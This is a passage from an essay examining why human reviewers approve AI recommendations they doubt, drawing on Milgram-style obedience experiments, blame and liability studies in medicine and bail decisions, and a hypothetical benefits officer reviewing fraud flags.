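People disagreed widely about AI, which these averages don't show. In the first bank study, the standard deviation of people's answers was 33 points with an AI and 24 with a colleague, and other studies showed a similar pattern. Most people chose something near an even split with a colleague, but more of them chose one extreme or the other with an AI. An employer could therefore have some reviewers who blame themselves for everything the software gets wrong and others who hardly blame themselves at all.

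People also assigned more responsibility to others than to themselves. In the final study, participants gave themselves 56 points and gave 64 to a person called Jo, who was in the same position beside an AI. A reviewer's manager may therefore hold the reviewer more responsible than the reviewer feels, regardless of who is legally to blame.

### Does feeling less responsible lead to approval?

Even if an AI makes reviewers feel less responsible, this may not be why they approve its recommendations. They might approve a doubtful recommendation for another reason, such as avoiding an argument, and then feel less responsible because that belief is comforting.

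Milgram thought the feeling of reduced responsibility came before obedience. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) explains that, in Milgram's account, people in the agentic state feel responsible to the authority but not for what it tells them to do. This resembles Bandura's distinction between duty and accountability.

The ratings Milgram collected can't show that he was right. His defiant participants claimed more of the responsibility than the obedient ones, but both groups gave their ratings afterward, when those who had refused had good reason to take credit for the decision and those who had gone to 450 volts had good reason to share the blame.

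Blass also offers evidence for an explanation that doesn't involve responsibility. He showed students a film of one of Milgram's participants giving shocks and asked them to rank six possible reasons why the man kept going. They ranked the experimenter's expertise first, just ahead of his right to give orders, but the difference was too small to mean much. If expertise was the reason, the man continued because he believed the experimenter's assurance that the shocks weren't dangerous. He could then feel fully responsible, because he thought he was doing nothing very bad. The students were only guessing at a stranger's motives, but the same distinction applies to reviewers. A reviewer who trusts the AI's expertise has been persuaded and doesn't need to hand responsibility to anyone.

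Jerry Burger's partial replication provides slightly better evidence on the order of events, because his team studied what participants said during the session as well as afterwards. According to The Psychologist, those who expressed a sense of responsibility for their actions were the least likely to go beyond 150 volts. Burger also lists diffused or missing responsibility among four features of Milgram's procedure that made refusing difficult. But the study didn't assign participants to feel responsible, so those who already meant to stop may have talked about responsibility to explain themselves.

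An experimenter has to vary responsibility to show that it affects behaviour. Bandura describes a 1975 experiment in which people could punish others for poor work with what they thought were electric shocks. Some set the strength of the shock individually, and others set it as a group. The groups punished more severely. This supports diffusion of responsibility, although people in a group can also influence one another in ways unrelated to responsibility.

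An older experiment comes closer to a reviewer's job. In *Socially Responsible Behavior as a Function of Observer Responsibility and Victim Feedback*, a 1967 doctoral thesis, Tilker adapted Milgram's procedure so that the participant didn't give the shocks. Each of the 45 participants, all male students, sat beside a "teacher" who gave the shocks. The student had to record the learner's answers and the voltage. The teacher and learner both worked for Tilker. If the student objected, the teacher had prepared replies, such as that the experiment required him to continue.

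Before leaving the room, the experimenter told a third of the students that the teacher had complete responsibility for the study and the learner's well-being. He told another third to settle any questions with the teacher. He told the rest that they themselves were responsible and that their decisions would be final. The students also differed in whether they could see and hear the learner, only hear him, or do neither.

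Students who had full responsibility and could both see and hear the learner stepped in earlier and spoke up for him more often. Because Tilker assigned the responsibility at random, the students can't have made it up afterwards as an excuse. But there were only five students in each of the nine conditions, and the instruction that made students responsible for the learner also gave them the authority to stop the experiment. Those in the first group had heard that the teacher's decisions were final, so they may have felt just as bad about the shocks but thought they had no right to interfere.

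A reviewer already has the authority that Tilker's instruction gave participants, but it is unclear whether feeling responsible adds anything to it. Tilker's results give some reason for doubt, because the clear effect appeared among people who could also see and hear the learner. Bandura cites Tilker's work as evidence that even a strong sense of responsibility does little to restrain people who don't see the harm they cause.

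Research on dishonesty is sometimes taken as proof that people use AI to shed responsibility. In two experiments from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had a machine report them, honesty fell to about 75% if they had to give it exact rules, about 50% if they chose examples for it to learn from, and about 15% if they only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

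In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research, Zoe Rahwan compares the machine to a buffer that lowers a person's moral accountability. But the vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than the machine. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people who wrote their instructions in ordinary language asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. These participants also stood to gain money, and they instructed the machine, whereas a reviewer responds to what it has already done.

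*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports that, in a task where people shared money with a recipient, those who attributed more responsibility to an AI were more likely to involve it, and those who involved it gave less. This could mean that people use an AI because they think it will take some of the blame, but it could equally mean that people who have used one to justify a selfish decision then persuade themselves that it was partly responsible.

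A better test would randomly assign reviewers to two groups with the same power to override an AI, make one group feel more responsible for the outcomes, and record each reviewer's private doubts before and after each decision. Recording doubts would help show whether responsibility makes reviewers more willing to act on a doubt or only makes them look harder at each case and so have more doubts.

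Suppose each group receives 100 wrong recommendations. The ordinary group doubts 40 of them, overrides 30 and approves the other 10 despite its doubts. The group that feels more responsible doubts 60, overrides 45 and approves the other 15. The second group does better overall, approving 55 wrong recommendations instead of 70. But both groups override three quarters of the recommendations they doubt, and the second group approves more recommendations despite doubting them, 15 rather than 10.

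## Could approving a doubtful output be the safer choice for the reviewer?

A benefits officer could feel fully responsible for a claimant and still confirm a fraud flag they doubt, because confirming it is less likely to get the officer into trouble. If the officer confirms the flag and it is wrong, they did what the software recommended and what colleagues do every day. If the officer rejects it and the claimant turns out to be committing fraud, the file will show that one named person overruled a correct recommendation.

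This explanation doesn't require any obedience. The two mistakes only have to cost the reviewer different amounts.

### How sure does a reviewer need to be?

Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's own estimation, that the AI is wrong. Let *A* be the blame the reviewer expects for approving a wrong output, *O* the blame for overriding a right one, and *e* the effort of overriding, such as writing a justification. Approving costs the reviewer *pA* on average. Overriding costs (1 − *p*)*O* on average, plus the effort, which the reviewer spends whether or not the AI is right. A reviewer who cares only about these costs should override when

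*pA* > (1 − *p*)*O* + *e*

which is the same as

*p* > (*O* + *e*) / (*A* + *O*)

If *A* is 4, *O* is 10 and *e* is 1, the threshold is 11/14, or about 79%. For a reviewer who is 60% sure that the AI is wrong, the expected blame from approving is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, while the expected blame and effort from overriding total 0.4 × 10 + 1 = 5. A self-interested reviewer therefore approves despite doubt whenever they are between 50% and 79% sure of an error. If both mistakes carried equal blame and overriding took no effort, the threshold would fall to 50%, eliminating this range.

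*A* and *O* can differ even if the employer is fair. Suppose the agency would give the officer 20 points of blame for either mistake, but discovers only a fifth of wrongly stopped payments, because few claimants appeal, and half of wrongly rejected flags, because auditors look for them. The expected blame is then 4 points for wrongly stopping a payment and 10 for wrongly rejecting a flag, as in the example.

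Some employers also penalize reviewers for every override, including the correct ones, by requiring a long form or putting a mark against their performance. These penalties count toward *e*. If *e* is larger than *A*, the threshold rises above 1, and even a reviewer who is certain that an output is wrong does better by approving it.

The formula leaves out conscience. If the officer in the example also felt bad about wrongly stopping a payment, and this counted as another 5 points, the threshold would fall to 11/19, or 58%, and an officer who was 60% sure would reject the flag. Reviewers don't explicitly do this calculation, but the formula makes the testable prediction that they will approve more doubtful outputs when the blame for overriding rises, even if the AI and their opinion of it stay the same.

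### Do people blame doctors for disagreeing with an AI?

Most of the evidence on blame comes from medicine, where researchers ask members of the public to imagine being jurors. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the patient came to harm. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

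*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. The table gives the public's average ratings, with higher numbers meaning less blame.

| AI's recommendation | Doctor's response | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
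| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

The ratings correspond roughly to *A* and *O*, because a doctor who accepted the advice had approved a wrong output and one who rejected it had overridden a correct one. When the AI recommended the standard dose, people judged rejection much more harshly than acceptance. But a doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave an unusual one, and many people would criticise that even if no AI were involved.

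Comparing doctors who gave the same dose removes this problem. In 2020, Americans rated doctors 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave than if it had recommended the other one. In 2023 the difference was 0.42 points, about a third as large. The two samples came from different survey companies, so attitudes may have changed less than this suggests.

When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it were about equally safe in 2023. A doctor who wants to avoid blame therefore has a strong reason to approve doubtful advice if it is conventional and little reason if it is not. Tacconelli and colleagues found much the same among 248 German doctors, who rated a colleague who accepted standard advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31. Their opinion matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

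The penalty for disagreeing looks larger in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

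Whether agreeing with the AI is safer for the radiologist depends on whether the AI flagged the scan. If it did and the radiologist wrongly agrees, the patient has an unnecessary follow-up test and probably nobody sues. If the radiologist wrongly disagrees, most jurors will side with the patient. So approving a doubtful alarm is safer. But when the AI finds nothing and the radiologist suspects a bleed, approving risks a missed bleed and overriding risks only an unnecessary test, so self-protection should lead radiologists to override the AI. The experiment didn't include false alarms, so this argument rests on the assumption that they seldom lead to lawsuits, although unnecessary tests can harm patients.

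The fraud flag that the benefits officer reviews is also an alarm. An officer who wrongly confirms it harms a claimant who may never complain, while one who wrongly rejects it lets through the fraud that the software is meant to catch.

How much blame a reviewer gets for disagreeing with an AI also depends on whether they can show their own work. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which a radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The radiologist overrode the same correct flag in both versions, but the extra reading was evidence of independent work.

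Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to agree: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals make such disagreements easier to use against radiologists by keeping the AI's findings permanently on the images. The paper also cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

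These experiments measure blame after a patient has been harmed and sued. They can't show how often each mistake leads to a lawsuit, which matters just as much to a doctor deciding whether to override. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another.

### Can a reviewer blame the AI?

A reviewer who follows the AI can still be blamed for a bad outcome. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts consider the professional responsible for the final decision, so a doctor who negligently follows a flawed recommendation can face a malpractice suit. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist thought a colleague would still be at fault if they trusted a machine's judgement about a patient who then died by suicide.

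An AI also seems to be no better a scapegoat than a human adviser. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had acted selfishly on advice from an AI or a human. They shifted slightly more responsibility to the human adviser than to the AI, by about two points, but punished the person who followed the advice just as much in either case. This fits Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people assign more responsibility to someone who works with an AI than to someone who works with a colleague.

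Blame may also depend on who carries out the final act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes scenarios in which either a human or an AI told the other to make money, and the other independently decided to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking. A reviewer who presses confirm also carries out the final act, but on the AI's suggestion, so observers might be more lenient.

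*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. In a moral crumple zone, people wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had little control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator. A benefits officer with forty cases waiting and no way to see how the software works could easily end up in this position. After a scandal, the agency could cite the officer's confirmation as proof that a person had checked the flag.

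Extra blame for both mistakes should make reviewers override more, provided they expect it in advance. In the formula, adding 10 points of blame to each lowers the threshold for overriding from 79% to 21/34, or 62%. But someone who discovers only after an accident that the organisation holds them responsible had no reason to act differently when they approved the doubtful output.

### What happens to people who override?

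Poland's public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they received. Advisers could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, a trade article, draws on a brief by the European Data Protection Supervisor to explain why overrides were so rare. Advisers had heavy caseloads and little training, and nobody had told them when to override the algorithm or how to justify it. Some local managers discouraged overrides and others banned them, because an override attracted attention from above.

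The managers' behaviour is good evidence that overriding was costly, although the low rate doesn't show how many advisers privately disagreed.

In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that those who missed this target risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was a guide and didn't decide coverage. Patients' families sued, and in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed.

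If STAT's account is right, staff were penalized for departing from the prediction even when it was wrong. This penalty is part of *e* in the formula, and the threat of dismissal could easily make *e* larger than *A*. A case manager could then be certain that a patient needed another week and still have a selfish reason to follow the algorithm.

A case the Wall Street Journal described in 2023 comes closest to approval despite doubt. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, was sure an AI alert had wrongly flagged a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and said a nurse who got it wrong faced disciplinary action. So she followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood.

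Beebe's account suggests she was protecting herself, but a nurse who thought only of the patient might have done the same. An unnecessary blood test does little harm and untreated sepsis can kill, so it can make sense to act on an alert that is probably wrong. The benefits officer can't justify approval this way if the agency could keep paying the claimant while someone checks the addresses.

High approval rates alone aren't enough to identify any of these motives. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence, 95% of the time. According to People Managing People, the European Data Protection Supervisor accepts that this may reflect justified trust in the system. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission to take actions such as running a command.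 That figure doesn't measure how often users approved despite doubts, because most of the requests were probably harmless and some users probably approved them without reading them.

### Do judges follow algorithms to protect themselves?

Better evidence comes from places where the incentives changed but the algorithm didn't. Judges in Kentucky decide whether defendants must post money to leave jail before trial. Before June 2011, they could already find out whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk of reoffending or missing court as low, moderate or high. That month, a new law began recommending that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

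In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) analysed about 131,000 of these decisions. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50%. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so part of the rise could have come from new information. After allowing for this, Albright estimates the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

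Albright's explanation is close to the formula above. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can show that a person kept in jail would have behaved well. A recommendation to release makes the visible mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to the state's advice.

The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have followed it because they thought legislators wanted them to. Also, no one recorded what the judges privately believed. Some may have long thought that low-risk defendants should go free and welcomed an excuse to release them. If so, they agreed with the recommendation, and it helped them act on their own judgement.

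*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The algorithm hadn't become more accurate before the vote, so the judges were probably responding to the risk of blame. But they might have detained more of these defendants even without a recommendation, because a crime by someone they released would look bad either way.

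Other judges ignore algorithms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of interviews with 23 judges and other legal officials in one US state. Judges there routinely disregarded a tool for predicting reoffending and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". People don't need to follow a tool to protect themselves if nobody objects when they ignore it.

### When should reviewers distrust their own doubts?

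Reviewers may also defer because they know the AI is usually right, even when they disagree with it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports a similar pattern among doctors who diagnosed ear diseases from images before and after seeing an AI's answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to its diagnosis in 395 of these, and 379 of the switched diagnoses (95.9%) were correct. When they rejected its diagnosis, their final answer was correct only 31.7% of the time. The AI was therefore right in at least 379 of the 499 disagreements (76%),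 and a doctor who knew this would have had good reason to think they were probably wrong when they disagreed with it.

How much a doubt should count depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. Suppose a reviewer suspects 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the reviewer will suspect 40 wrong outputs and 190 correct ones. Only 17% of the suspected outputs are wrong, so the reviewer should usually approve them. If 300 are wrong, the reviewer will suspect 240 wrong outputs and 140 correct ones, and 63% of the suspected outputs are wrong.

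In the first case, a reviewer who takes the AI's record into account no longer believes the output is probably wrong, so approving it isn't approving despite doubt. In the second case, a reviewer who reasons correctly still believes the output is probably wrong. If wrongly approving and wrongly overriding were equally harmful, a reviewer who cared only about getting the answer right would override it. A reviewer who faced the blame in the earlier example, with its threshold of 79%, would approve it.

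An employer could test whether a reviewer defers because of the AI's record or to avoid blame by changing one thing at a time. Better information about the AI's accuracy should change the behaviour of a reviewer who defers because of its record. Removing the blame for honest mistakes should not affect that reviewer, but should lead a self-protective reviewer to override the AI more often.

An AI's overall record can also mislead a reviewer who knows something specific about a case. The fraud software might be right about 95% of all claimants but wrong about most of those who moved house mid-month. The benefits officer has seen that mistake before, so the 95% figure is a poor reason to confirm the flag.

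## Does distance from the people affected make approval easier?

The benefits officer sees a reference number, two addresses and a risk score, and will probably never meet the claimant. In the earlier blame formula, an officer who counted a wrongly stopped payment as 5 points of bad conscience needed to be 58% sure of an error before overriding. If distance reduces those 5 points to 1, the threshold rises to 11/15, or 73%. An officer who is 60% sure of an error would then approve the recommendation instead of overriding it.

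A reviewer's distance from the person affected, from the authority and from the harmful act can all differ. For example, an officer reviewing a claim may work miles from the claimant but two desks from a supervisor, and may be able to stop the payments with one click.

### Moving the learner closer

In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram describes four versions of his experiment that differed in how close the learner was to the participant. In the closest version, the learner got a shock only when his hand rested on a plate. At 150 volts he refused to put his hand there, and the experimenter told the participant to force it onto the plate. Haslam and colleagues checked the counts against Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

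| Where the learner was | Reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Next room, with audible protests | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Same room, a few feet away | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Same room, hand held on the plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |

Hearing the learner protest made almost no difference to obedience, but far fewer participants obeyed when he was in the same room (28 of 80) than when he was next door (51 of 80). The final drop, from 16 obedient participants to 12, could easily be chance, and the act itself also changed because participants had to use physical force.

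According to The Psychologist, virtually everyone in Milgram's pilot studies was willing to go to the end when they could neither see nor hear the learner. This was too much obedience for his purposes, so he added the pounding. The comparison with a pilot is loose, but it suggests that some sign of objection matters a good deal, even if a louder one adds little. A reviewer who sees only a score gets no sign of objection from the people affected.

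Milgram suggested several reasons why closeness reduced obedience. Seeing someone suffer may arouse empathy that merely knowing about it does not. A visible person is also harder to put out of mind. One participant who couldn't see the learner said, "It's funny how you really begin to forget that there's a guy out there." A better case file might reproduce some of the effects of closeness.

Milgram's other reasons are harder to apply to an overseer at a desk, and a photograph of the person affected would reproduce none of them. A participant in the same room as the learner might feel ashamed at being watched, and the learner could become an ally against the experimenter. The participant also saw the act and its effect together, instead of pressing a switch in one room and hearing a cry from another. Finally, people may have learned restraint towards anyone close enough to hit back.

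Closeness can also be personal. In a little-known version of the experiment, the learner was the participant's friend or relative. He was still in the next room, but only 3 of 20 participants went to the end. Tomasz Grzyb describes a milder case in Holistic News' *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*. About half of participants refused to continue when they believed that they and the learner were similar, a belief that took only two minutes to create.

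### When the experimenter gave orders by telephone

The version in which Milgram's experimenter left the room is also the one in which he gave his orders by telephone. Milgram compared it with a version in which the experimenter sat a few feet away and the learner mentioned a heart condition. Obedience fell from 26 of 40 people to 9 of 40, or 22.5%. (Macmillan's *Table 9.3 Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions* prints 20.5%, which doesn't match any whole number of people out of 40.)

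The drop may be somewhat smaller than these two figures suggest. Haslam and colleagues list another version in which the experimenter left recorded instructions, and 15 of 40 people obeyed. Across the two versions, 24 of 80 people obeyed, or 30%.

In the telephone version of Milgram's experiment, some participants secretly gave weaker shocks than they were told to. Milgram thought they found this easier than openly defying the experimenter. Their deception spared the learner but left the experimenter believing they were following instructions. A reviewer who delays acting on a flag they doubt might likewise protect one claimant while leaving the agency unaware of the software's mistake.

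In other versions, the experimenter returned shortly after a participant had refused him by telephone, and he could often get the participant to continue. This suggests that distance from an authority helps people refuse only while the authority stays away. The benefits officer's supervisor may work in another building but can still come by with a list of last week's overrides.

### Varying both distances at once

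Milgram never put the participant and the learner in one room and the experimenter in another. He also ran his versions at different times, so something besides distance might have changed between them. Dolinski and Grzyb addressed both problems in an experiment published in 2024. They randomly assigned 160 people to four groups, each with 20 women and 20 men. Each group had a different arrangement: the participant shared a room with the experimenter, the learner, both or neither. The procedure stopped at the tenth button, or 150 volts.

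SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* gives the totals for each factor, so every participant appears in the table twice.

| Arrangement | Pressed all ten buttons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 69 of 80 | 86% |
| Experimenter elsewhere | 59 of 80 | 74% |
| Learner in the room | 57 of 80 | 71% |
| Learner elsewhere | 70 of 80 | 88% |

At least one of these figures is slightly wrong, because the first two add up to 128 obedient people and the last two to 127, but the error is too small to affect the pattern. The learner's effect is reasonably clear on a simple test of these counts, while the experimenter's is borderline.

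Both effects are much smaller than Milgram's, perhaps because of the early stop. Most of Milgram's participants also continued to 150 volts, and many participants here who would have refused at a higher voltage had no chance to do so.

Dolinski and Grzyb explain the results by arguing that participants in Milgram's experiments are torn between hurting the learner and letting down the experimenter, who has prepared the study, hopes for useful data and has already paid the participants. If participants give more weight to harming someone who is in the room with them, they should obey most when alone with the experimenter and least when alone with the learner.

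The totals fit this prediction. Participants alone with the experimenter pressed more than 9.8 of the ten buttons on average, and by subtraction, 11 or 12 more of them obeyed fully than in the opposite arrangement. But the totals don't show whether the two distances reinforce each other or simply add up. They also can't show whether people wanted to spare the experimenter's feelings or feared his reaction. That difference matters in an office because a reviewer who rejects a software flag doesn't have to spare the software's feelings but may still fear the supervisor's reaction.

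Most AI reviewers are in a position like that of the group in which the participant, the learner and the experimenter sat in separate rooms. Of the 70 people who obeyed with the learner in another room, at most 40 were in the group with the experimenter beside them. That leaves at least 30 of the 40 people in the separate-rooms group, or 75%, who pressed every button. Moving the experimenter to another room therefore did not lead to widespread refusal when the learner was also out of sight.

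### Who presses the switch?

In Milgram's main experiments, obedience was highest, at 92.5%, when another teacher pressed the switches and the participant only read out the questions. In the pooled model by Haslam and colleagues, this indirect role multiplied the odds of full obedience by about nine.

Some of that increase may have come from working alongside the person pressing the switches, an accomplice who obeyed without trouble. Obedience also rose somewhat when accomplices urged participants on. Refusing would also have accomplished less, since the accomplice might have continued without the participant.

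The benefits officer's confirmation directly stops the payments. Other reviewers are further from the harm. One might approve a list of names that goes to an investigation team, which passes its findings to a payments office. Each person can then see the harm as the result of someone else's decision. An agency that adds a second and third approval to make its process safer may be giving every reviewer this same distance from the harm.

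### Does a name or a face help?

An agency can't seat every claimant beside an officer, but it could put a name, a photograph or a short statement in the file. Research on charity once made this look promising, because it found that people give more to help a particular person than an unspecified one. This identifiable victim effect is difficult to test because identifying someone usually also provides information about them. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) avoided this problem by giving participants no personal details. Participants were more willing to compensate people who had lost money when the losers had already been chosen than when they were about to be chosen.

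Recent replications of related studies have failed. FORRT's replication record for *Sympathy and callousness*, a 2007 paper on donations, lists one attempt, by Maier and colleagues (2024), who found an effect of 0.000 with a narrow confidence interval. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated another classic experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no support for the claim that a single identified victim attracts more help. Neither result rules out an effect on caseworkers, who decide about one person at a time and are not giving away their own money, but the results give agencies little reason to expect much from adding a name and a face.

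Radiology offers evidence from professional work, since many radiologists rarely meet the patients whose scans they read. In a 2008 study described by the Radiological Society of North America, 15 radiologists saw patients' photographs alongside their scans, and all said they felt more empathy. Three months later, researchers showed the same radiologists 81 of the examinations without the photographs. These examinations had incidental findings, meaning abnormalities outside the scan's original purpose. The radiologists left about 80% of the incidental findings unreported.

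This figure almost certainly exaggerates the effect. The researchers chose examinations in which radiologists had found something the first time, so a second reading could hardly do better than the first, but it could do worse. Radiologists would probably have missed some of the findings the second time even with the photograph still there.

A follow-up corrected this by changing the order. According to AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports*, the radiologist Yehonatan Turner randomly divided 96 examinations into three groups, each read twice, three months apart. The photograph appeared only at the first reading for 32 examinations, only at the second for 38, and at neither for 26. Diagnostic Imaging reports that readings with a photograph scored higher on all four of the study's criteria, which included incidental findings and recommendations for treatment, and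 that the group without photographs showed no consistent change.

That is better evidence that a photograph makes radiologists more thorough, but it doesn't show that sympathy is the reason. The radiologists said the photographs also revealed medical information, such as visible signs of illness. More findings and recommendations also don't necessarily make a report more accurate.

A much larger study seems to point the other way. *Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging* analysed 60,543 reports, about 18% of which were signed while the patient's record displayed a photograph. The odds of recommending more imaging were 15% lower in those reports. Only 7.5% of reports overall contained such a recommendation, so the difference is about one report in a hundred. Seeing a photograph may have made radiologists more careful about recommending another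 scan, but patients with photographs on file may also have differed from the rest. It is unclear whether the patients with photographs received better care.

None of these studies tested whether radiologists would contradict an AI. Researchers who study AI advice have more often given a face to the AI than to the people affected. In *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024), people agreed less with an AI that had a human identity, although an earlier study found that a picture of a doctor increased reliance. In *More Isn't Always Better*, giving three AI advisers photographs, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to the accuracy of people's decisions.

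No published experiment seems to have tested whether seeing a name, photograph or statement from the person affected changes how reviewers respond to the same AI advice. In the closest study, by Liel and Zalmanson, crowd-workers followed wrong advice less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact, but they did not see anyone affected.

Such an experiment would have to separate sympathy from information. Suppose the claimant writes, "I moved on the 14th and told you the same week." An officer who reads this may reject the flag because the claimant now seems real, or because the sentence explains the mismatched addresses. Researchers could give one group the ordinary file, a second group the same file with the date of the move added in neutral words, and a third group the claimant's own statement with a name and photograph. If the second and third groups overrode the flag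 equally often, the date would explain the overrides. Researchers would also need to ask each officer privately what they believed, to learn whether the statement created new doubts or made officers act on doubts they already had.

I suspect the statement helps more than the portrait, because it gives a hesitant officer something to write in the override form.

### How closeness could do harm

Every refusal in Milgram's laboratory was a good decision, because nobody deserved the shocks. But many fraud flags are correct, and sympathy can make a reviewer reject those too. Closeness to the people affected is useful when it helps reviewers act on their doubts, but mostly harmful when it leads them to reject outputs they don't doubt. In the earlier example with 300 wrong outputs in 1,000, the reviewer suspected 240 of the wrong outputs and 140 of the correct ones. If photographs led the reviewer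 to reject 100 more of the suspected outputs at random, about 63 of those would be wrong. If the reviewer instead rejected 100 random unsuspected outputs, only about 10 would be wrong.

Identifying the people affected can also help the wrong people. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, warned that identifiable victims are likely to receive excessive resources compared with victims who are only statistics. The failed replication makes this less of a worry for charities, but a caseworker might still favour claimants who photograph well or write fluently over those who send nothing. A photograph also reveals characteristics that should not affect the decision. Mallari, Inkpen and colleagues (2020), in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, studied how different ways of presenting a defendant's race influence people's judgements about reoffending. An agency that added photographs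 to its fraud files would need to check whether such characteristics were influencing its decisions.

Closeness to colleagues and managers is a similar risk. People in the coins experiment who felt closer to whoever had set the rule were more willing to say they would follow it. A friendly supervisor who believes in the software could therefore make objecting harder.

Being closer to the people affected can also distress an overseer, but distress doesn't reliably lead to refusal. In Milgram's pilot studies, some participants could dimly see the learner through a silvered glass. They often turned their heads away but kept giving shocks, and one explained, "I didn't want to see the consequences of what I had done." In the later experiments, the people who obeyed reported slightly more tension at the worst moment than those who refused. An officer with forty upsetting statements to read before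 lunch could relieve the distress by rejecting the bad flags, but skipping the statements would be quicker.

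## Does the description of the reviewer's job change what reviewers do?

The benefits officer's agency can rewrite the officer's job description more easily than it can bring claimants closer. It could tell the officer to "confirm the output", ask for a "second opinion" on it, or name the officer the "decision owner". The officer would have the same screen and power to reject a flag in each case. But "confirm" implies that the software's output is already the decision, "second opinion" implies that the output is the first opinion, and "decision owner" implies that the decision is the officer's.

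No published experiment seems to have compared different descriptions of the reviewer's job while keeping the AI the same. The idea that the description matters is an inference, mostly from obedience research in which experimenters changed participants' roles. Those experiments usually changed the work as well as its description.

### Examiners and teachers

Grzyb and Dolinski argue that Milgram's participants were called teachers but acted more like examiners. They tested the learner and punished his mistakes, but were not responsible for how well he had learned. A real teacher shares the blame when a pupil does badly, so Grzyb and Dolinski expected real teachers to be less willing to give shocks.

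The researchers tested this with 80 people, 40 in each group. The learner, who worked for the researchers, had to memorise eight pairs of syllables. In the examiner group, he studied alone for about eight minutes. In the teacher group, the participant taught him for those eight minutes, and he improved until he answered quickly and without mistakes. After that, the procedure was the same for both groups and stopped at 150 volts.

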